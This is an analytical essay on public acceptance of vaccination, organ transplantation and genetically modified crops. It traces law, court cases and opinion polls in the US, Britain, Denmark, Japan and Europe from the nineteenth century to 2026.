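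By 1913, according to the anonymous columnist, a large percentage of the population was unvaccinated. The columnist thought that most objectors had no scruples, wanted to avoid the bother, and were swearing falsely that vaccination was against God's will. But the declaration in the 1907 bill required parents to say they conscientiously believed that vaccination would harm their child. The law used "conscience" for what was often an objection to the expected harm rather than to vaccination itself, so we can't tell from the number of exemptions how many parents objected in principle.

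The columnist argued that "compulsion always begets resistance", at least until strict enforcement turns obedience into a habit, and gave the example of compulsory schooling, which few people still resisted by 1913. The English record is consistent with the claim that compulsion causes resistance, since organised opposition formed around the penalties and refusal rose while they were in force. It does not prove the claim, because smallpox was also becoming less of a threat, which gave parents less reason to vaccinate. England never tested whether strict enforcement would make vaccination a habit, because enforcement weakened until the National Health Service Act of 1946 repealed the vaccination laws, with effect from 1948.

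American courts, by contrast, upheld compulsory vaccination. Campaigners had persuaded several states to repeal it in the late nineteenth century. When smallpox reached Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1902, the city's health board ordered all adults to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused and was fined five dollars. In Jacobson v. Massachusetts (1905), the Supreme Court ruled that a state may restrict individual liberty when great dangers threaten public safety. The ruling settled what states could legally do, regardless of public opinion. Every state now requires the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine for entry to public school, although most let parents opt out for religious or personal reasons.

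### Collapses without compulsion

If compulsion were the main cause of resistance, acceptance should have been secure in Britain after compulsory vaccination ended in 1948. For a time, vaccines did well in both countries. Polio fell sharply after Jonas Salk's vaccine arrived in the mid-1950s, and Nuwarda and colleagues say this strengthened public acceptance of vaccines in general. It did so even though the American company Cutter Laboratories released batches containing live polio virus in 1955, which permanently disabled 200 children and killed ten.

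Later scares based on much weaker evidence did more damage. In 1974 a study described 36 children who had severe neurological problems after receiving the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Newspapers and broadcasters told the families' stories, and doctors disagreed in public. Uptake of the whooping cough vaccine in Britain fell from 81% in 1974 to 31% in 1980, and major epidemics followed. An official inquiry found the risk extremely low, and uptake eventually recovered without the government making vaccination compulsory again.

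The United States had a similar scare in 1982, after a television documentary, but vaccination rates fell less there. Nuwarda and colleagues credit the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which both kept recommending the vaccine. School requirements may also have helped.

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper on twelve children that linked the MMR vaccine to autism. Large studies found no link and the Lancet retracted the paper in 2010, but vaccination had dropped in the meantime. In 2008 British health authorities declared measles endemic in England and Wales for the first time in fourteen years.

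People can abandon a voluntary vaccine within a few years. The British parents who held back did so because of a supposed danger, and there is little evidence that they had come to think vaccination was morally wrong.

### What American polls have measured

Gallup (2024) has the longest record of opinion on childhood vaccination in the United States. The figures below are percentages of American adults, and the questions had the same wording each time. A different company conducted the 1991 poll.

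| View | 1991 | 2001 | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is extremely or very important that parents vaccinate their children | not asked | 94 | 84 | 84 | 69 |
| Vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent | not asked | 6 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Certain vaccines cause autism in children | not asked | not asked | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| The government should require all parents to vaccinate their children | 81 | not asked | not asked | 62 | 51 |

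The share of people calling vaccination extremely or very important fell by about 25 percentage points. Just over half of that drop went to "somewhat important", which rose from 4% to 17%, while the share saying vaccination was not very or not at all important rose from about 1% to 12%. The share giving the top two answers had already fallen from 94% to 84% by 2015, so COVID-19 can't explain that part of the decline.

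Exposure to criticism of vaccines also doesn't fully explain the later fall. In 2001, 39% of Americans said they had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the possible disadvantages of childhood vaccines. By 2019, 79% said so, yet Americans rated vaccination just as important as they had in 2015. In 2024 the share who had heard that much was down to 63%, but the importance rating was fifteen points lower than in 2019.

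None of these questions measures moral acceptance in the strict sense, because none is about whether it is permissible to vaccinate a child. The first is about how much it matters that parents do it, and the last is about whether the state should make them. Very few Americans seem to reject the practice outright. The health research organisation KFF (2025) and the Washington Post surveyed more than 2,700 parents, of whom 6% called themselves "anti-vaccine", 48% "pro-vaccine" and 45% "somewhere in the middle". But the belief that parents have a duty to vaccinate, and that the state may enforce it, has weakened.

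How much support there is for enforcement depends on the question:

| Requirement described in the question | Who answered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Government should require all parents to vaccinate against contagious diseases (Gallup, 2024) | Adults | 51% |
| Healthy children must have the MMR vaccine to attend public school, because of the risk to others (Pew, 2025) | Adults | 69% |
| Government should require healthy children to be vaccinated to attend school (Reuters/Ipsos, 2026) | Adults | 74% |
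| Students must have measles and polio vaccines to attend public school, with some exceptions (KFF/Washington Post, 2025) | Parents | 81% |

The third figure comes from CMM's *Poll Finds Americans Trust Vaccines* (2026), a trade magazine's summary. Gallup's question covers all parents and offers the alternative that vaccination is "something the government should stay out of", which encourages people to express a general view of government. KFF's question roughly describes existing law, including its exceptions, so parents who plan to claim an exemption could agree with it.

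The same gap between support for a vaccine and support for mandating it appears within single surveys. *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults, found that 84% said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks, while 69% supported requiring it for school. At least 15% therefore thought the vaccine worthwhile but did not support the requirement.

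### How far the fall is partisan

Pew has asked about the school requirement four times. Its figures for Democrats and Republicans include people who lean towards each party:

| Support for requiring MMR in public schools | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 82% | 82% | 70% | 69% |
| Democrats | 83% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| Republicans | 79% | 79% | 57% | 52% |

Before the pandemic, Republican and Democratic support for vaccine mandates differed by at most seven points. Republican support then fell by 27 points, while Democratic support did not change. Republicans and those who lean Republican make up roughly half of adults, so their drop lowered national support by about thirteen points, which accounts for the whole decline. Generational replacement is far too slow to have caused this. People who dislike mandates may also have shifted toward the Republican Party,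 but that alone would not have changed total support.

Republicans have turned against requiring the MMR vaccine for school much more than against the vaccine itself. In 2025, 78% still said that its benefits outweigh its risks, down from 91% in 2016. At least 26% of Republicans therefore hold this view but do not support the requirement.

Gallup's broader questions show a less purely partisan pattern. In 2024, 94% of Democrats called childhood vaccination extremely or very important, compared with 65% of independents and 54% of Republicans. The figure for Democrats matched the figure for the whole country in 2001. Fewer people in each group wanted the government to require vaccination, with 74% of Democrats, 43% of independents and 39% of Republicans in favor. Independents were much closer to Republicans than to Democrats. Democrats' support for a requirement was somewhat below the national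 figure of 81% from 1991, but the sample included about 300 Democrats, so this difference could be chance.

COVID-19 vaccines probably affected some of these answers. Gallup didn't name any specific vaccines when it asked whether vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, and 32% of Republicans said yes. When KFF asked Republican parents about specific vaccines, at least eight in ten were confident that MMR and polio vaccines are safe for children, but only 22% were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of February 2026, 81% of Republicans and 92% of Democrats said vaccines for diseases such as measles are safe for children, and overall opinion had barely changed since 2020.

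Republican support for school vaccine requirements was steady until 2019 but had dropped by 22 points at Pew's next survey, in March 2023. The COVID-19 mandates may have helped turn Republicans against the older ones, which would fit the columnist's theory from 1913. But Democrats lived through many of the same mandates and their support held, so compulsion alone cannot explain the drop. Republicans may have been reacting to the new vaccine, to the officials promoting it or to what their own leaders said about it, and these polls can't separate those causes.

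Parents' behaviour also differs by party, though less than opinion of mandates does. Among the parents KFF surveyed, 22% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats had skipped or delayed at least one childhood vaccine other than those for flu and COVID-19. The rate was 46% among parents who had homeschooled a child, most of whom do not have to meet a school's vaccination rules.

### American vaccine policy in late 2026

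Scepticism about the vaccine schedule now comes from the US government. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had suggested that MMR vaccines can cause autism, dismissed and replaced the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In 2026 the CDC cut the number of immunisations it recommends for children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*.

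Medical groups won a court order halting the new schedule, and the government's appeal was pending in June (Law360, *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*). In August President Trump responded to a legal setback with an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out (Law360, *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). By late September the CDC's process for making vaccine recommendations had stopped working, according to Stobbe's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026).

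These changes have affected trust in the people who run vaccination. *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that trust in federal recommendations on childhood vaccines fell from 71% in June 2025 to 60% in March 2026. In the March poll, 35% trusted the AAP's guidelines more than the CDC's, and 8% trusted the CDC's more. Some of the new distrust probably comes from people who favour vaccines. In KFF's survey, 40% of Democratic parents and 5% of Republican parents expected Kennedy's changes to make childhood vaccines less safe. So descriptive legitimacy can fall because supporters of a technology distrust the people now in charge of it.

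States, which set school vaccination requirements, are also under pressure. Florida announced plans in 2025 to abolish its requirements, and CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* indicates how active state legislators were by July 2026.

More parents are also using the exemptions that already exist. In the 2025–26 school year, 4.2% of kindergartners were exempt from at least one vaccine, up from 3.6% the year before, and the share was above 5% in 24 states, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (updated August 2026). Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) shows that medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so the rise comes entirely from religious and personal ones. As in England after 1898, these categories cover several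 motives. Most parents who told KFF they had skipped or delayed a vaccine gave side effects and safety as their main reasons.

Over the same six years, MMR coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2% to 92.4%. This change is smaller than the shift in the polls, but measles spreads so easily that a community needs about 95% coverage to prevent outbreaks, and all but 11 states are now below that. ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) reports 5,412 infections and ten deaths in the United States in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with fewer than 300 infections in all of 2024.

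On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization ruled that the United States had lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000, meaning that one strain had circulated for at least twelve months. PAHO (2026) announced the same for Mexico and Bolivia. Kennedy's department still recommends the MMR vaccine. Some people are changing their minds as measles spreads, as they did in Marylebone in 1894 when disease spread there. ABC News has reported that health officials are seeing more interest in vaccination.

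## How did organ transplants become accepted?

Organ transplants have kept broad public support, while vaccination is losing it. In five national surveys between 1993 and 2025, at least nine in ten Americans favoured donating organs for transplants. But the surveys began about 25 years after surgeons started transplanting hearts as well as kidneys, which raised the hardest moral question.

A healthy person can give away a kidney and live. The first successful kidney transplant, in 1954, raised the question of whether doctors may operate on one person for another's benefit, but the donor could decide for himself whether to take part. A heart has to come from someone who is dead, yet it spoils quickly without blood. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had stopped working. A surgeon could take that heart to save someone else only if the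 patient was already dead, because otherwise taking it was killing.

### The first heart donors

Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town in December 1967. The donor, Denise Darvall, had a fatal head injury after a car hit her. No country had a law on brain death, so Barnard followed the old standard, which required the heart to stop. According to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, his team switched off the ventilator and waited until her heart had shown no electrical activity for five minutes. A state medical examiner then pronounced her dead, and the surgeons opened her chest.

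In 1968 Senator Carl Curtis of Nebraska pressed the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard on who had decided to stop the ventilator of his donor, Denise Darvall, and when. According to Time magazine, Barnard replied that neurosurgeons had declared Darvall dead two hours before it was stopped, "so we were on the safe side".

Surgeons' own doubts faded within months. Barnard shocked many of them when he said he would take a beating heart from a donor with indisputable brain death. Two months later, most of the world's transplant surgeons accepted the practice at a congress in New York, Time reported. One of them, James Hardy, warned that it might take longer to persuade parts of the public that it was morally permissible.

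In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as death. The patient had to be unresponsive, with no movement, unaided breathing or reflexes, and a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, finds that the committee's main stated reasons were practical: the burden of treatment on patients and families, and its cost to the health system. Under the new criteria, doctors could switch off a ventilator without seeming to kill the patient, and surgeons could take organs while blood still reached them. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that a new definition needs an argument for why losing one organ, the brain, amounts to the death of the whole organism.

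Most early heart transplant patients did not survive. Barnard's first patient lived 18 days, and the first American recipient, an infant, lived seven hours, according to Stanford Medicine's *Magical moment*. Surgeons performed 104 heart transplants in 1968, and only ten of the patients survived. In 1970 they performed 18 worldwide, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *50 Years of Heart Transplants*.

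Poor results explain this pause better than a moral retreat does. The early drugs against rejection also disabled patients' defences against infection. Surgeons returned to heart transplants in large numbers in the 1980s, once they had better drugs, and more than half of recipients now live at least ten years, according to Science News' *50 years ago, a pessimistic view for heart transplants* (2018). Better medicine removed the objection that the operation killed its patients, which depended on poor results, but no drug could settle whether the donor was dead.

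### American law changes the definition of death

Consent was easier to deal with. In August 1968 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, approved one that let people donate their organs by signing a document before witnesses. The commission's *Real World Impact of Our Acts* calls this model law revolutionary, but the law did not define when a donor was dead.

In May 1968 Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain haemorrhage after a fall, arrived at the Medical College of Virginia. About twenty hours later, surgeons took his heart and kidneys without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death. In 1972 a Virginia court cleared the doctors because Tucker's brain had already stopped functioning. According to Clinton, this was the first time American law accepted loss of brain function as death.

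In 1970, Kansas passed the first statute on brain death, at the request of a university transplant programme. It gave two definitions of death, one based on circulation and one on the brain, and it explicitly mentioned transplants. The legal scholar Alexander Capron and Leon Kass, the critic of IVF, complained that this suggested a lower standard of death for donors than for everyone else. They drafted an alternative that never mentioned transplants, and so helped to find an acceptable legal basis for them.

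By 1980, state laws on death differed, so a patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another. The Uniform Determination of Death Act of that year resolved most of these differences. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or after "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The national associations of doctors and lawyers both endorsed it. Clinton counts 37 states that have enacted it, and *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* reports that all fifty follow it as a standard.

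People agreed on the Act's wording while still disagreeing about what death is. Some critics thought that only the physical destruction of the brain proved death, while the philosopher Robert Veatch thought that permanent loss of consciousness was enough. A presidential commission chose a position between the two and deliberately avoided the philosophical question, because a clearer theory would have lost support. The commission that had drafted the Act began trying to revise it in 2020 but gave up in 2023 without reaching a consensus. Doctors cannot reliably test every function of the brain, and more families now challenge the diagnosis in court.

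The public may never have accepted the idea behind the law either. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes an Ohio study in which a third of the public supported taking organs from patients they did not regard as dead. In a 2015 survey of 1,096 Americans, 71% thought organ donation by an irreversibly comatose patient should be legal, even after being told that removing the organs would cause death. Many people seem to accept transplants because the patient cannot recover and agreed to donate, whether or not the patient meets the legal definition of death.

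### What the early polls leave out

There is little evidence of what the public thought about heart transplants when they were new. Pollsters in the late 1960s mostly asked people whether they would donate, and someone can refuse to donate without thinking that transplants are wrong. Adrian Kantrowitz, the surgeon who performed the first American heart transplant, recalled in *America's First Human Heart Transplantation* (1998) that the public's reaction was "generally favorable", but he was writing about his own operation thirty years later.

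A fuller American survey with a similar focus, probably from the mid-1980s, found that 94% of respondents had heard of transplants, 50% would donate their own organs and 19% carried a donor card. Its abstract, reproduced on the blog *Up to your ears in ponder* (2007), concludes that people strongly supported transplants but were less keen to donate. This evidence neither shows nor rules out that the public was alarmed at first and later accepted transplants, since nobody seems to have asked the right question in 1968 and repeated it.

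Denmark is a clearer case of alarm followed by acceptance. It was the last country in Europe to adopt brain death as a legal criterion, in 1990, after a long and intense public debate. Nordfalk, Olejaz and colleagues (2016), in *From motivation to acceptability*, describe a shift over three decades from marked opposition to strong support. In 2014 they asked 1,195 Danes about their general attitude to organ donation and transplantation, repeating a question that the health authorities had used in 1995, 2001 and 2006. By 2014, 91.9% were positive and 2.2% negative. The series starts five years after the law changed, so it can't show how much the debate or the law changed opinion, but it does show approval growing as transplants became routine.

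### Nearly everyone approves and about half sign up

The longest American series comes from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant system. HRSA's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025) covered 10,008 adults and compared their answers with those from four earlier surveys:

| View | 1993 | 2005 | 2012 | 2019 | 2025 |
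|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support donating organs for transplants | 93.5% | 92.9% | 94.9% | 90.4% | 92.7% |
| Support presumed consent | not asked | 41.9% | 51.1% | 56.3% | 53.3% |
| Would opt out under presumed consent | not asked | 29.7% | 23.4% | 34.4% | 37.2% |
| Payment would make them likelier to donate their own organs | 12.0% | 16.7% | 25.4% | 34.2% | 41.3% |

The first three surveys were by telephone and the last two mostly online, so small changes between 2012 and 2019 may come from the change in method. The 1993 figure is also uncertain. *The Gift of Life*, an article on donation law, reports 85% support in that year's Gallup poll. HRSA's figure is higher, possibly because it leaves out people with no opinion. If so, support among all adults has risen since 1993, because almost everybody gave an answer in 2025.

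Support for donation barely changed, but many more people agreed to become donors. The share of Americans who had given permission on a driving licence or donor card rose from 28% in 1993 to 53% in 2005, according to American City & County's *U.S. Public Is Taking Action to Support Organ Donation*. In 2025, 53% said they had signed up as donors, while about four in ten supporters of donation had not.

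Few of the people who have not signed up as donors seem to object in principle. Among those who were willing to donate but had not signed up, 30% gave health reasons, 21% wanted more information and 16% feared that doctors would not treat them if they were seriously ill. When HRSA asked people who did not want to donate whether anything could lead them to sign up, 71% named conditions under which they might, and only 4% said that nothing could.

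Americans also became less certain that brain death is irreversible, even as their support for donation grew. HRSA's *2012 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Behaviors* (2013) found that the share who strongly disagreed that brain-dead people can recover fell from 45.3% in 2005 to 34.3% in 2012. The share who strongly supported donation rose from 39.4% to 48.8% over the same period.

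People who support organ transplants disagree about presumed consent, under which the state treats everyone as a donor unless they opt out. In 2025, 53% of Americans supported presumed consent, about forty points fewer than supported donation. The gap was wider in Denmark, where 30.4% supported presumed consent and most people who were positive about donation rejected it. Nordfalk and colleagues conclude that Danes care most about deciding for themselves. England introduced presumed consent in 2020, and *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* found that around 80% of people supported donation both before and after the change, although on average only 56% were willing to donate.

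### Payment

The biggest change in the American surveys was in attitudes to payment. The share of people who said payment would make them more likely to donate their own organs after death rose from 12% to 41%, and the share who said the same about donating a family member's organs rose from 12% to 39%. Both shares had already doubled by 2012, before the surveys moved online. Yet the ban on organ sales that Congress passed in 1984 still stands.

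These answers are about motives, and someone can admit that money would sway them and still think that nobody should offer it. Polls on the ban itself have produced conflicting results. *55 Percent Favor Financially Compensating Organ Donors* (Ekins, 2012) reports that 55% of Americans would let healthy people under medical supervision sell organs to patients. *The Sale of Human Organs for Transplants* (Marist Poll, 2016) found 55% against legalising sales and 33% in favour. The two polls don't show that opinion turned against sales, because the first question mentioned medical supervision, which makes a sale sound safer.

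Marist also asked about morality, and after sixty years of kidney transplants, 49% of respondents still called it wrong for someone to sell an organ to a patient who can afford the price. Some opponents of legal sales agreed that legalisation would reduce the risks, so safety was not their main objection. As with commercial surrogacy, the medical procedure is the same whether or not anyone pays.

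### Japan's thirty years without a heart transplant

Japan started heart transplants as early as other countries. In 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada performed its first, at Sapporo Medical College, and the recipient died. Critics doubted that the patient had needed a new heart and that anyone had properly confirmed the donor's brain death. Miyashita, Alexandrino and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in advanced heart failure care in Japan*, write that Wada was charged with murder, though he never stood trial. No Japanese surgeon performed another heart transplant until 1999.

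Surgeons continued to transplant other organs, taking kidneys from living donors and, with the family's consent, from people whose hearts had stopped. The conflict returned whenever surgeons used a brain-dead donor. After doctors at Tsukuba University transplanted a kidney and pancreas from such a donor in 1984, a patients' rights group filed a murder complaint. The next year the health ministry published criteria for diagnosing brain death but said that doctors could not use them to judge a patient dead.

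*Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking* (Sato, Akabayashi and Kai, 2005) traces how Japan got out of this deadlock. In 1990 the prime minister's office set up a commission, which held public hearings. In its final report in 1992, the majority held that society had already reached a consensus on brain death, and the minority disagreed. Both groups accepted transplants from donors who had clearly consented.

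The law of October 1997 followed from that overlap. Brain death counted as death only if the patient had agreed in writing both to donate and to that way of determining death, and the family could still refuse. Two patients in the same condition could therefore be legally dead and legally alive, depending on whether they had agreed to donate. Capron and Kass had feared this result from the Kansas statute. Kato (2013), in *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death*, defends the arrangement because it protected people who rejected brain death and caused no serious disruption apart from a shortage of organs.

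Public hostility does not fully explain the delay. Kato cites surveys in which most Japanese people accepted brain death as early as the 1980s, in proportions similar to those elsewhere. Sato and colleagues combined newspaper, broadcaster and government polls from 1982 to 1999. They found that approval of transplants from brain-dead donors rose, and opposition rose by less, as undecided people made up their minds. Many had no opinion until surgeons had carried out the first transplants under the new law, after which strong opposition to the law died down.

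Some scholars blame Japan's delay on Shinto and Buddhist ideas about the body. Kato thinks religion played a part but points out that most Japanese families cremate their dead, and that the Wada case had damaged trust in doctors. A comparison with the United States supports the explanation based on distrust. Both countries had a disputed heart donor in 1968, but a Virginia court ruled for the surgeons within four years, while Japan left the question unsettled for 29 years. The Wada transplant was a trigger event, and its effect lasted because no institution resolved the doubts it raised.

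A revision passed in 2009 and in force from 2010 allowed families to consent when the patient's wishes were unknown, and allowed children to donate. Vargas Meza and Oikawa (2024), in *Japanese Perception of Organ Donation and Implications for New Medical Technologies*, give the number of deceased donors before and after:

| Deceased donors in Japan | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| After the heart stopped | 71 | 9 |
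| After brain death | 5 | 68 |
| Total | 76 | 77 |

The kind of donor changed almost completely, which made more hearts available, but the total number of donors stayed almost the same. The pandemic may have lowered the figure for 2020, but Kato had already found that the total was flat soon after the revision. In 2022 Japan had 0.9 donors per million people, compared with 7.88 in South Korea and 44.5 in the United States.

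Japan's organ donation rate is low partly because people are reluctant to donate. Only 39.5% of respondents in a 2021 Japanese survey had agreed to do so. Limited hospital capacity is another reason. Miyashita and colleagues report that 896 hospitals are registered to assess brain death, but only about half can do so, and 194 have ever had a donor. The low donation rate is therefore poor evidence that the Japanese public still thinks transplants are wrong.

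### Donors who showed signs of life

Doubts about whether organ donors are really dead returned in the United States in 2024. At a hearing that September, members of Congress heard about a Kentucky man whom doctors had declared dead in 2021. He reportedly woke on the way to the operating room to have his organs removed. The surgeons did not operate, and he survived.

In the week after the story spread, an average of 170 people a day removed their names from the national donor registry, ten times as many as in the same week of 2023, according to ABC News' *People opt out of organ donation programs*. In France, where the law presumes consent, news of the foreign case raised the number of people joining the refusal registry from about 100 a day to 1,000.

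Federal officials reviewed 351 cases in which a planned donation had not gone ahead. In July 2025 the health department announced that 103 had concerning features and that 73 patients had shown neurological signs incompatible with donation. Much of the concern was about donation after circulatory death, in which doctors withdraw life support and surgeons take the organs once the heart has stopped. This avoids the dispute over brain death, but the team has to plan the retrieval while the patient is still alive.

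In May 2025 HRSA ordered new safeguards. Under the resulting proposal, relatives or staff could pause a donation if they thought the patient was regaining brain function or might feel pain. Several commenters wanted separate consent for a newer technique that restarts blood flow in the donor's body after death. The technique revives the 1968 question of when a donor is dead, because American law counts the loss of circulation as death only if it is irreversible.

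The 2025 drop in deceased organ donors has had only a small effect on transplants so far. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations* reports that the number of deceased donors fell for the first time in over a decade, and that surgeons performed 116 fewer kidney transplants than in 2024, out of roughly 28,000 a year. Total transplants still rose, from 48,150 to just over 49,000. The group that linked the fall to public mistrust also advocates for more living donation, and its figures can't show how many donors were lost because of mistrust.

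HRSA's latest survey cannot show whether the scandal changed moral opinion, because its interviews ran from September 2024 to February 2025. They overlapped with the Kentucky story but ended before the federal review and most of the later reports. People who left the registries may still think that transplants are morally right. They feared that doctors would declare them dead too soon, an objection that depends on how donation is carried out and that the new safeguards are meant to address.

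## Why did genetically modified crops stay contested?

Unlike transplant patients, people who eat GM food rarely get a benefit they would notice. Scientists make a GM crop by altering a plant's genes in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. The first GM food sold in the United States, a tomato that softened slowly, was on the market for only a few years. The crops that spread after 1996 were mainly soybeans, maize and cotton with traits meant to help farmers. Some survive a weedkiller, so farmers can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Others make a protein that kills certain insects. Farmers saved work or lost less of their harvest, and companies such as Monsanto earned money from patented seed.

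Farmers quickly adopted genetically modified crops where the law allowed it. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, reports that the area planted grew 113-fold between 1996 and 2018, to 191.7 million hectares in 26 countries. Only about 121,000 of those hectares were in the European Union, 95% of them in Spain, and all were planted with one type of insect-resistant maize.

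Adoption of genetically modified crops did not lead to public acceptance in the United States or Spain. Most Americans in Scott and colleagues' 2013 sample opposed genetic engineering. In Spain, support for GM food fell from 66% in 1996 to 35% in 2010, even though Spanish farmers were growing GM crops during that period.

### What people objected to

The clearest objection in principle was that GM food is unnatural, which no safety test could change. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) analysed a 1999 survey of about 16,000 people in the EU's fifteen member states. Among opponents of GM food, 92% agreed that it was fundamentally unnatural even if it had benefits. But 57% of its firmest supporters also agreed, so this belief alone was not enough to make people oppose it.

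Other objections depended on circumstances. People worried about health risks that might take years to appear, and they resented eating unlabelled GM ingredients. Many saw no need for the products because European shops were already full of food.

Critics also objected to corporate control. Seed companies' contracts often barred farmers from saving seed for the next year. Gaskell also found that some people doubted governments could regulate an industry they were promoting, and suspected that scientists on television might have a financial interest. Publicly owned seed and independent regulators could meet these objections, but they could not satisfy someone who thinks nobody should patent a living thing.

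Even the objection that genetically modified crops are unnatural didn't apply equally to all of them. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) reported support for two kinds of engineered apples that could resist disease and so need less pesticide. Only 33% supported "transgenic" apples, which contain genes from other species, but 55% supported "cisgenic" apples, whose added genes come from apples or plants that breeders could cross with them. For roughly a fifth of Europeans, the problem seems to have been where the genes came from rather than genetic engineering itself.

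### Optimism came back, but support for GM food did not

The best long record comes from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, which covered biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010. One question was whether biotechnology would improve life over the next twenty years, make it worse or have no effect. The researchers' index is the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists, divided by the percentage who gave any of the three answers. In 2010, 53% were optimists, 20% were pessimists and 7% expected no effect, which gives (53 − 20) / 80, or about 41 on a scale from −100 to 100.

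Another question, asked from 1996, was whether GM food should be encouraged. The table gives both results for six countries. The GM food figures are percentages of people with an opinion.

| Country | Optimism, 1991 | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 | GM food, 1996 | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 53 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 52% | 37% | 35% | 44% |
| Spain | 82 | 61 | 75 | 74 | 66% | 58% | 53% | 35% |
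| Italy | 65 | 21 | 65 | 48 | 51% | 42% | 42% | 24% |
| France | 56 | 25 | 49 | 46 | 43% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Germany | 42 | 23 | 33 | 12 | 47% | 42% | 22% | 22% |
| Greece | 70 | −33 | 19 | 35 | 49% | 21% | 14% | 10% |

Optimism about biotechnology fell in all six countries during the 1990s and then recovered, at least in part. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) found that optimism was back to its 1991 level across the EU as a whole. But support for GM food kept falling. Between 1996 and 2010 it dropped in all fifteen older member states except Austria, where it had started at 22%. In Denmark it dropped by only one percentage point.

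Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003), in *Climate change for biotechnology?*, noted that opposition in Britain had eased after 1999 and argued that the public was still open to persuasion. British support rose from 37% to 46% by 2002, but fell to 35% in 2005.

The fall in support for GM food was already clear by 1999, but the later comparisons are less reliable than the earlier ones because the questions changed. In 1999 the question about GM food described food that was higher in protein, kept longer or tasted different, while in 2010 it described plants that resisted disease, grew faster or made better food. The optimism question also changed. Until 2005 half the sample was asked about "biotechnology" and half about "genetic engineering", but in 2010 everyone was asked about both together.

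Generational replacement can't explain the fall either. In 2005, people aged 15 to 25 were no less willing than older people to support GM food, and those over 65 were more likely to be critical or have no opinion, so the deaths of older people should, if anything, have raised support.

Medical uses of genetic engineering stayed popular. Europeans broadly approved of using modified bacteria to make insulin, and of genetic tests for inherited disease. In 2005 they also judged gene therapy morally acceptable, although they thought it risky. So the public had not turned against genetic engineering in general, and many people who rejected modified food would presumably have accepted medicines made with the same technology.

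### Usefulness and morality counted for more than risk

Gaskell's explanation for this difference comes from how people combined four judgements. The surveys of 1996 and 1999 asked whether each application was useful, whether it was risky, whether it was morally acceptable and whether it should be encouraged. Yes-or-no answers to four questions allow sixteen combinations, but only three were common:

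- Supporters thought the application useful, acceptable and free of risk.
- Risk-tolerant supporters thought it risky but also useful and acceptable, and wanted to encourage it anyway.
- Opponents thought it useless, risky and morally unacceptable.

The last two groups both saw a risk, and what separated them was whether they thought the application useful and morally acceptable. For medicines, almost half of those who fitted one of the three patterns in 1999 were risk-tolerant supporters:

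| Application | Opponents, 1996 | Opponents, 1999 | Risk-tolerant supporters, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 7% | 8% | 41% |
| Medicines | 9% | 13% | 47% |
| GM crops | 21% | 34% | 33% |
| GM food | 39% | 53% | 25% |

These percentages exclude respondents who skipped a question or whose answers fit none of the three patterns. For GM food, that was about half the sample, so the 53% classed as opponents in 1999 were only 24% of all respondents.

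The patterns are also weak evidence of people's reasons. Hardly anyone called GM food useful but immoral, or acceptable but useless, so the survey can't show whether usefulness or moral acceptability mattered more. Some people may simply have disliked GM food and answered every question accordingly.

Gaskell's survey and the 2010 survey are both consistent with people accepting a modest risk for a clear benefit but refusing a serious risk. In the 2010 survey, safety was the strongest predictor of support for GM food, well ahead of benefits, fairness and unease about its unnaturalness. This seems to contradict Gaskell, but the analysis included no measure of moral acceptability. It also measured safety using statements about whether GM food was safe for the respondent's family and for future generations, and people who reject those statements are expressing more than a belief that it carries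 some risk.

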